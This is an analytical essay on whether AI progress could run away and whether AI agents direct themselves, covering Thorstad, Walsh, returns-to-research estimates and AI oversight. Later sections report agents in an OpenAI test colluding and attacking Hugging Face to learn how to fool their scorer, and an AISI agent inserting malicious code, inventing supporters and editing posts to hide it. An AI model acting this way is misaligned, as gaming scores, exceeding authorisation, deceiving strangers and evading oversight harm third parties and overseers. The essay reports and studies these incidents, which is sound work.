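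Chalmers tries to supply the missing reasons, so the butterfly comparison is not enough to dismiss his argument. Floridi also has his own account, in which AI separates agency from intelligence. A dishwasher cleans plates without understanding them, and a phone beats a chess master without thinking. Such machines succeed partly because people have filled the world with sensors and data that suit them. In an earlier version of the argument, *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.*, Floridi called such machines "ordinary artefacts" and said the real problem was "Humanity At Large".

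Floridi's separation of agency from intelligence is convincing, but it does not support his conclusion that people can disregard apocalyptic visions of AI. Omohundro's chess machine disables its off switch because that leads to more wins. It needs to be good at choosing actions, but it does not need consciousness or understanding in Floridi's sense. The danger can therefore grow if agency does, even without intelligence.

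### The responsibility objection

Calling AI a force of nature may also do political harm by drawing attention away from the people responsible for it. Suppose a company lets an untested AI agent delete records without asking anyone, and the agent deletes the customer database. If the manager says that the AI went rogue, the staff will ask how to protect themselves from AI rather than who allowed the agent to delete records. People do not hold anyone responsible for an earthquake, so they put their effort into shelters. If the public sees AI the same way, it may not question the firms that chose the product, the release date and the safeguards.

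Lanier told UnHerd that treating AI as an alien intelligence reduces people's choices and has "a way of paralysing us". The technology publisher O'Reilly describes the singularity as a mental map that has shaped investment and government policy. Neither point shows that these descriptions of AI are false, since a description can serve a company's interests and still be accurate. People may also have motives for holding the opposite view. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

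The objection assumes that firms talk about a singularity to avoid responsibility. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a good test because he does talk about one. In a lecture he gave in Oxford in May, published in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), he wondered how to "get my mind right with living through the singularity". But he also said that it would be hubris or insanity to think building AI was without risk, and that societies would have to choose how to direct it and share its benefits. He thought slowing down would probably be good if the world could coordinate it.

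Clark said less about the pace of development. Without a global slowdown, he said, "we are left with the current situation", in which rival developers are locked in competition. He did not discuss whether Anthropic, one of those developers, could slow down by itself. The record of other firms is similarly mixed. OpenAI disclosed what its models had done to Hugging Face and shut them down, while industry witnesses told the US Senate that AI development was unavoidable. The complaint that firms treat the race as something that happens to them is therefore better supported than the charge that they disclaim responsibility for their systems, which is too broad.

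Not everyone who sees AI as an artefact wants to place more of the burden on its makers. Narayanan and Kapoor object to heavy restrictions on releasing models partly because these fall on the companies that build the tools rather than the people who misuse them. They prefer resilience, meaning better defences throughout society, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying people who find security flaws. Lanier's point about human choices is compatible with both this policy and much stricter rules for developers.

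### Worms and toads

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program he had written to copy itself from one computer to another. To prevent copies from piling up, he made it check whether each machine was already running one. He worried that administrators would fake a positive result, so he made the program ignore one positive result in seven. The copies piled up anyway, slowing or stopping thousands of machines within about a day, and Morris could not call them back.

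Living things can escape in the same way. In 1935, Australian scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles but spread across the north of the country, and nobody has found a way to get rid of them. As with the worm, people made every decision at the start but had little control afterwards. So the fact that people make AI is not enough to show that it will stay under human control.

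Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more hopeful lesson from computer worms. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. People dealt with them by writing safer software, testing it automatically and fixing holes faster, without restricting access to computers. The two researchers admit that the transition was painful and that AI may upset the balance again, with schools, hospitals and power grids especially exposed.

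AI may be harder to stop than a computer worm in one way and easier in another. When engineers close the hole that a worm uses, the worm keeps trying it, while an AI agent may look for another. But a leading AI model needs expensive chips that somebody owns and can switch off, whereas a worm can run on almost any computer and a toad needs only food and a warm pond. Open-weight models weaken this control because anyone can download and run them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think these models are only months behind the best closed ones.

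### "More grown than made"

In his Oxford lecture, Clark said that people do not fully understand AI because it is "more grown than made". Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point. Clark argued that if AI advances as far as he expects, people cannot treat it as a normal technology. Morris could at least read his own program and find the mistake, which a model's developers cannot do.

But growing something is still a human activity. A brewer does not know what each yeast cell is doing, but controls the temperature and can pour the batch away. Clark's phrase gives us good reason to doubt that developers can predict or fully specify a model's behaviour, but little reason to think they cannot stop running it.

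Clark's account of Anthropic is stronger evidence. When he returned from parental leave in February 2026, some colleagues had stopped writing code and were managing AI systems that wrote it. In one experiment, a single person ran a team of nine AI research agents. People had moved into what he calls a verification layer, where they check the machines' work. Narayanan predicts the same shift from building to evaluating. But Clark adds that Anthropic's model, Claude, now also writes many of the documents in which staff reason about strategy. Such reasoning is part of the decision-making that Narayanan says AI is not reducing. Clark also says that one of the largest tasks is working out how people can "productively get out of the way", because they often slow the systems down.

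Narayanan says institutions decide for themselves how much to hand over to AI, and Anthropic's staff are choosing to hand over more. Clark works for the company that sells Claude, so he has an interest in making it sound powerful. Still, his report suggests that organisations may remove human checks because the checks are slow, long before any machine tries to.

### What would count against each view

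Narayanan and Kapoor say that a better model would not be evidence against their view, because they expect AI to affect society slowly even if capabilities rise quickly. They do make two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that won more debates than a champion, or raised more money for charity than a professional, would not strictly refute the second prediction, which covers only persuasion against people's own interests. An industry that reorganised itself around AI within two or three years would more directly refute the whole framework.

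They have also become slightly more cautious. In September 2025 they said that the framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. In July 2026 Narayanan called it correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, though he still argued that self-improvement would not automatically lead to superintelligence. In August, according to their list of essays, *At a glance*, the pair published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

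Floridi asks for something in present or foreseeable computer science that makes superintelligence even remotely plausible. Writing shortly before ChatGPT appeared, he supported his case by saying that no program had passed the Turing test and that all of them still used tricks from the 1960s. That is no longer a fair description of chatbots. But Floridi considers passing the test necessary for intelligence, not sufficient, and he can count any new success as another task that a machine does without thinking. He criticises belief in the singularity as irrefutable, but his own denial that machines are intelligent is similarly hard to refute.

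Clark predicted that a team of people and an AI system would make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize in April 2027, that autonomous companies would be earning tens of millions of dollars by November 2027, and that AI systems would be able to design their own successors by December 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that 2027 will look pretty much like 2025. These predictions about 2027 might all come true, since a few companies without human managers could exist while most offices hardly changed. Clark's prediction about successors is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but even if it came true, they would ask what the new systems were allowed to do.

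## Whether AI progress could run away

AI progress might not run away even if AI systems can design their own successors by the end of 2028, as Clark expects. Good thought that it "unquestionably" would, but each successor might be harder to design than the last, or might need chips that nobody has made yet. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines acceleration as self-sustaining if AI systems keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. AI companies now increase both inputs every year, so faster progress alone is not evidence that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

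### Returns to research

AI research gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements, but better AI systems get more research done. Economists weigh these effects using a number called the returns to research, or r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort to date doubles. Software is twice as efficient if the same chips can do twice as much work with it.

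Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and that r is 1.2. To double the software's efficiency, they have to increase the cumulative effort by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, so each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who need only 1.78/2, or 0.89, times as long. For any value of r, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

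| r | Research per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 24.6 years | infinite |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years | infinite |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 0.72 times | 3.4 years | 3.6 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. When r is below 1, progress continues but slows. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

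### Estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied this question in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought. Cunningham and colleagues cite that report and a 2024 study as evidence that past software progress would not have sustained itself with a constant number of human researchers. Runaway progress would therefore depend on AI systems adding to the research workforce.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The paper's many co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark, Eth and Davidson. The 90% intervals for the estimates are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09, from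 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes values below 1.

Chan and colleagues calculated what the central estimates would mean if AI systems did all the research and nothing else held them back. They started from evidence that software improvements double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

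This result also depends on how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time. The averages that Chan and colleagues used imply that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. The usual assumption, as Ord (2026) describes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is that doubling the researchers at most doubles the pace, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. If the pace exactly doubles and r stays at its average of about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years instead of 17 months, which would still be very rapid.

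Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly during the years that Ho and Whitfill studied, and some improvements work well only on very large models, so they may have credited software with gains that came from more chips, which would make their estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make those estimates too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped.

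Ord also points out that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion", in which greater efficiency lets the same chips run more and more AI researchers of the same ability. Even a reliable value of r above 1 would therefore not by itself show that machines were about to become superintelligent. Ord thinks a labour explosion may be a lower limit on what could happen, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

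All these calculations assume that AI systems do the whole job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models what happens before then. It separates two effects of better technology, which lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the model, the tasks depend on each other, so making AI cheaper at the tasks it already does brings less and less benefit while people are still needed for the rest.

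### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He rejects the claim that their general intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above ours.

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion. Rapid growth often levels off, as population growth did. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim is initially implausible and needs very strong evidence, not just proof that an explosion is physically possible. This is fair, but Chan and colleagues make a much weaker claim than Bostrom. They ask whether AI could compress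 years of progress into months, which requires far less growth.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

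He also expects bottlenecks. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Some of the slow parts may be physical, such as mining materials, building factories and generating electricity.

Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. Chipmakers have made transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and at that size quantum effects interfere with their operation. Packing more of them into the same space also requires more electricity, which can overheat the chip. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. Engineers may find ways around some of these limits, but he expects growth to slow while they look.

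Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling had improved only linearly while computing power had grown exponentially.

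Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet much worse at designing computers, so the example does not connect intelligence with design ability. The example also comes from the very beginning of computing, when good ideas were easier to find.

Bostrom's model assumes that improving a machine becomes easier in proportion to how intelligent the machine already is. He based this on Moore's law, assuming that chip capacity had kept doubling with roughly constant research effort. But the effort needed to keep up that pace rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Correcting this error removes his reason for expecting hyperbolic growth.

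### Walsh's arguments

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) agreed with many other AI researchers that machines would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that they would then improve themselves exponentially.

He argued that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This applies to the models that use r, where progress means running more AI researchers of the same kind. Chan and colleagues admit that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. They conclude that the models may underestimate the effect of making each AI more capable, but by the same reasoning, the models may also overestimate the effect of adding copies.

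Walsh also saw no reason why a runaway should start at human-level intelligence. People may be clever enough to build a machine that surpasses them, but that machine may not be clever enough to start a runaway. This is a good objection to the view that reaching human level is sufficient, but, as Walsh acknowledged, it does not rule out a threshold at some other level.

Walsh considered one of the strongest arguments to be that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, had made computers much better at recognising speech, but people had made every improvement to deep learning itself. That was a fair description in 2016, but it isn't now. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and that in one experiment they found better solutions to an AI safety problem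 than human researchers did. Walsh's distinction still matters, because writing code for AI research is not the same as finding the next big improvement.

Like Thorstad, Walsh expected diminishing returns, and he added that the problems might get harder faster than the machines improved. He also thought that intelligence might have a ceiling. Primates with brains of a given size tend to live in groups of a certain size, for example, and complex systems may impose similar limits on thinking. Nobody knows whether such a ceiling exists or, if it does, how far above the human level it is.

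Walsh's last argument concerns problems whose difficulty grows explosively with their size. Suppose a planner has to check every combination of a set of items, and each extra item doubles the number to check. A computer that is 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more items. But people rarely solve such problems by checking everything. A delivery company, for example, needs a good route, not necessarily the best one. Walsh accepted this, but pointed out that some problems are hard to solve even approximately.

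### Growth despite diminishing returns

Diminishing returns alone do not prevent a runaway. In the table above, r = 1.2 means that each doubling takes 78% more research than the last, yet progress still accelerates because the research workforce doubles each time. Ord shows the same thing using equations that economists developed to explain why growth does not explode. Once better software supplies the researchers, these equations allow hyperbolic growth even though ideas keep getting harder to find. Thorstad is right that replacing human researchers with AI doesn't replenish the supply of easy ideas, but the number of researchers also matters.

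Moore's law, one of Thorstad's main examples, illustrates this. If the number of transistors doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. An 18-fold rise in research effort is about four doublings. So the industry got roughly five doublings of its product for each doubling of effort, and r was about 5. Chip progress did not run away, because the extra transistors did not do the research. This estimate counts spending on equipment as well as people, so r would be lower for research labour alone, but it shows that r can be high even when research effort rises steeply.

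The gap between computing power and performance depends partly on how people measure performance. In chess, every 400-point gain in rating multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a rating that rises linearly means odds that rise exponentially. Similarly, Walsh noted that exponential growth in intelligence would look linear on a logarithmic scale. Whichever scale researchers use, a runaway depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one.

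An explosion also doesn't require anything to become infinite. Ord argues that AI improves in steps, because somebody has to design, train and deploy each new system before it can help with the next. He calls the time each step takes the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, capability always stays finite, but it can still grow faster than any exponential. Suppose a system's capability starts at 1 and increases by its own square every six months. It goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and after two and a half years it is about 3.3 million. In a continuous version of the same equation, capability would reach infinity after six months.

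Ord notes that even Kurzweil doubted that knowledge could become infinite in a finite world, and preferred an equation in which it grows extremely fast but stays finite. But Ord's argument only describes what would happen if each system made the next improvement large enough, and does not provide the evidence that Thorstad asks for.

### Chips, energy and experiments

Runaway progress in AI software could begin on chips that companies already own. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million human researchers, if expert-level AI systems needed no more computing power to run than today's. Leading companies employ only thousands of researchers. The estimate comes from dividing the about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, that the computers can generate each day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on a day's worth of research tasks.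 It could be ten times too high or too low.

These AI researchers would all have to share the same chips for their experiments, so ten times as many researchers would not mean ten times as many experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

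Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily AI companies substitute research labour for computing power, and got opposite results from two models. In the simpler model, labour replaced computing power easily, so a runaway looked possible. The other model took into account that experiments on the largest AI models need more and more computing power. In that model, substitution was almost impossible, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips.

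Much depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments. If methods that work on small models fail on models thousands of times larger, every new idea needs an expensive test. But researchers can already make some accurate predictions from very small models, and AI systems might find ways to improve those predictions. More efficient software would not solve the problem by itself. Chan and colleagues explain that it reduces the computing power needed for a given experiment but also makes the leading models larger in effect, so a realistic test grows in proportion. The 2025 estimates are also based on limited data, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call them inconclusive.

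Training also takes time, and leading companies can spend three months or more on a single run. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling of efficiency takes only 2.6 months and the ninth takes about two weeks. Efficiency could still double that quickly, because one training run could deliver several doublings at once and developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch. But a forecast that ignores the length of training runs is likely to be too fast.

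Experiments in the physical world are slower still. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of the drug company Pfizer simulated a researcher who has to test ideas one at a time. Intelligence helps the researcher choose which idea to test but doesn't make the test quicker. Even a researcher who always chose perfectly took about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, so it is more an illustration than a discovery. It also applies much less to AI research, where an agent can change a program and see the result within minutes or hours. Progress in AI might therefore accelerate long before progress in medicine or manufacturing does.

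Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, the amount of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. It is less clear how they would do this in biology, where checking an answer may mean growing cells for weeks.

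If software progress does need more chips, the main limits become money and electricity. The computing power that companies use to train leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. At four times a year, it would be about 1,000 times greater in five years. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for this. Local opposition can also limit data centre construction. It led American developers to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

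### What the measurements show

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI test results into one score. Cunningham and colleagues used it to estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration. Across past models, a given percentage increase in computing power has raised the score by a fairly steady number of points, and they assume that better software has the same effect as more chips. They also take r to be about 1, because software efficiency and the main inputs to research both seem to have roughly tripled each year. With these numbers, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have to increase Anthropic's research output by at least 15%.

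The actual gain per point seems to be smaller than 15%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that increase came from the 16 points, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. At 15% a point, it would have risen about ninefold.

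The engineers reported the fourfold figure themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A study of experienced programmers in early 2025 found that AI made them slower. In a 2026 survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers said AI made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Both findings suggest that each point is worth less than 9%.

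But the 15% threshold is also uncertain. If r were 1.9, the highest of Epoch AI's central estimates, the threshold would fall to about 8%, slightly below the estimated gain. This comparison is rough because the two groups measure research effort differently, but the conclusion depends heavily on r. Each point is probably also becoming more valuable. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining itself but may do so soon.

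METR also measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete. Its testers record how long tasks take a skilled person, then find the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. This length, called the time horizon, doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the recent trend continued, AI systems could by mid-2028 complete research projects that take a person several months.

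The shorter doubling time is evidence of faster progress, but not of a self-sustaining loop, because computing power and staff were also growing quickly over the same period. The test cannot measure a system that completes nearly all of the test's longest tasks, so the trend becomes harder to follow as systems improve. Success on test tasks also does not always carry over to real work.

Companies measure automation more directly. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. These figures don't measure how quickly the research advances, because a company could automate a quarter of its research and gain little speed if its staff then spent their time waiting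 for experiments to finish.

Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That is double their own estimate of their productivity gain, which suggests that counting lines exaggerates the benefit. A comparison of research decisions provides better evidence. Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. This result is important because choosing what to try next is a skill people have often expected to remain human, although Anthropic was testing its own product.

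OpenAI says the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the AI is at least somewhat useful. But the company also found that GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days. Such failures matter because the slowest remaining task can hold up the rest of the research.

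In a forecasting study that METR published in August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and better software, would triple by 2029. Skilled general forecasters gave 8%. These forecasts are more than a year old, and much of the automation has happened since. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains had not reached the threshold for an explosion but were probably approaching it.

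### What would show that the loop sustains itself

The clearest evidence would come from a company whose software efficiency doubled faster each time while its staff and computing power stayed constant. Companies are unlikely to hold them constant, because their rivals would keep buying chips. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much extra staff and chips contribute to progress, then check whether the remaining progress is still accelerating.

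A company could also test each new model directly by giving it to some randomly chosen research teams and the previous model to others with the same number of people and chips. If the new model scored two points higher on the Epoch index, its teams would need to make about 32% more research progress to meet the 15% threshold. The test would have to measure finished improvements to AI models, since lines of code and staff impressions are poor substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest settling the dispute over experiments by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

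One year of fast progress would not be enough to show that AI progress was running away. AI may be good at improving only some parts of the software, and progress would stall when those parts had little room left for improvement. For example, suppose that two processes each use half of the computing power in training. Even if AI improved one of them so much that it needed no computing power, training would become only twice as efficient. Several successive doublings, each faster than the last and spread over different parts of the work, would be much stronger evidence of a runaway.

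Thorstad's view would gain support if AI systems came to do nearly all AI research and doubling times still did not shorten. Either r would be no higher than 1, or something else, such as experiments, would be holding progress back. AI could also improve rapidly at programming, mathematics and its own design, where computers can check the answers, but slowly at work that gives less clear feedback. Such a loop could sustain itself without producing the all-round superintelligence that Good described.

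AI companies hold most of the data needed to judge whether progress could run away. Nobody outside knows how much they spend on running AI systems that do research, compared with staff and experiments. They also use new systems internally before releasing them, so a self-sustaining loop could begin before outsiders could detect it. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how fast their software is improving and what share of their research AI does.

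## Whether AI systems direct themselves

If AI systems did only what people asked, people would remain in charge even if progress were very rapid. Since July 2026, many headlines have described AI agents as having "gone rogue", and several experts have replied that the agents were only doing their assigned work. The two sides disagree partly because "self-directed" can mean three things, some more worrying than others.

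Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to cut the cost of her phone plan and goes to bed. If the agent compares prices overnight and has a recommendation by morning, it has done *unsupervised work*. Nobody watched it, but she set the aim and would accept everything it did. In an example from Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), the agent cancels the plan. This saves money by *unauthorised means*, which she didn't approve and would have refused. If the agent used her account to campaign for a politician, it would be pursuing an *ungiven end*, because nobody asked it to do that and it wouldn't save her any money.

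People buy agents to work unsupervised, so the argument is about the other two, unauthorised means and goals the user didn't give. These call for different remedies. The woman could guard against unauthorised means by telling the agent not to cancel anything. Better instructions would do little about a goal that didn't come from her instructions, though she could still withhold her password.

An agent's means and ends can look alike to an observer. It may collect passwords because they help with its task, as instrumental convergence predicts for almost any task. The passwords are an end only if the agent keeps collecting them when they no longer help with anything else.

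### Whether a machine can have purposes

The philosopher John Searle denied that machines have goals of their own. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book for matching Chinese symbols so well that people outside take him for a fluent speaker. The man understands none of the conversation, and Searle argued that a computer, which also only manipulates symbols, understands nothing either. He pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm gets nobody wet, and on his view a program that simulates wanting something likewise doesn't want it. In a 2014 review of Bostrom's book on superintelligence, he dismissed the fear that machines would set out to destroy people because they wanted to, arguing that machines have no desires.

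In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argued that a system has goals if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them. For example, anyone who assumes that a chess program is trying to win can predict that it won't give away its queen, but hardly anyone could predict its moves from the currents in its circuits. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was accurate and useful, even though no line of the program contained that rule.

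If Searle is right, no machine can have a goal that people didn't give it, whatever it does. Dennett's view implies that people can find out whether a machine has such a goal by observing it. On his view, it does if they can predict its behaviour better by assuming that goal than by assuming the one they gave it.

Omohundro's chess machine would disable its off switch whichever philosopher is right, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger is the same either way. Searle accepted that people could program robots to kill. His argument may matter for whether anyone can blame a machine, but it doesn't help a company predict what its agents will do. When predicting this, people can use "wanted" and "believed" as shorthand for the reasoning an agent writes out and the actions that follow.

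### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models. It intended them to work separately and without internet access, but left off many of the safeguards it applies to its products.

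METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

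The trouble began mainly with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. They thought this wouldn't be enough, because the published description of ExploitGym led them to expect the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this. The agents could have passed by submitting the flag, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

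Many early commentators assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to learn how the scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it. They had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
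| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or passwords in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A chance to reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the primary motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records were for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and they describe their AI analysts as often unreliable. What a model writes before it acts may also differ from what caused the action. The exact figures therefore deserve little weight, but the scorer's lead over helping other agents is too large to dismiss.

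The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged the same limit but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to take part. One agent asked the others whether it should email a real researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it. The investigators searched about 1,300 agent records and found at most six agents that had considered alerting a human, none of which did so.

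The agents at OpenAI clearly used unauthorised means. Many of them had identified the limit before they crossed it, whereas the agent that cancels a phone plan may have misunderstood what its user wanted.

### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge on simulated networks, which its staff ran 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, the staff allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs (about 8%).

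In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to argue for it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the actions.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions also belonged to one sustained effort. The overall 8% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would behave like this on its own.

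AISI concluded that the agents acted to complete the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. The prompt only partly explains the behavior, because in other runs an agent did the same things even though it had the instructions it needed for a legitimate solution.

In the AISI case, too, the agents used unauthorised means, but there is no clear sign that they pursued a goal they had not been given. The means were unauthorised even though AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because permission to use the internet does not include permission to deceive strangers. AISI is still unsure how far the agents believed their targets were part of a fictional test. If they did, we could infer less from the deception about how they treat real people, although the maintainer and the risk were both real.

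### An assigned score or a new aim

Several experts thought the agents at OpenAI had simply pursued their assigned goal too hard. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune (2026) that the system found an unexpected way to reach its goal but "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had cheated but not gone rogue. In Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier compares such agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. He argues that this will always be possible, because people never specify their goals completely.

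The motives in the table mostly support these experts, since nearly every agent in the sample was looking for something that might help it pass. But Schneier, who wrote before METR published its findings, assumed the model didn't understand the difference between solving the task and stealing a solution. Many of the agents drew that distinction in their reasoning, so clearer instructions may help less than the comparison with a genie suggests.

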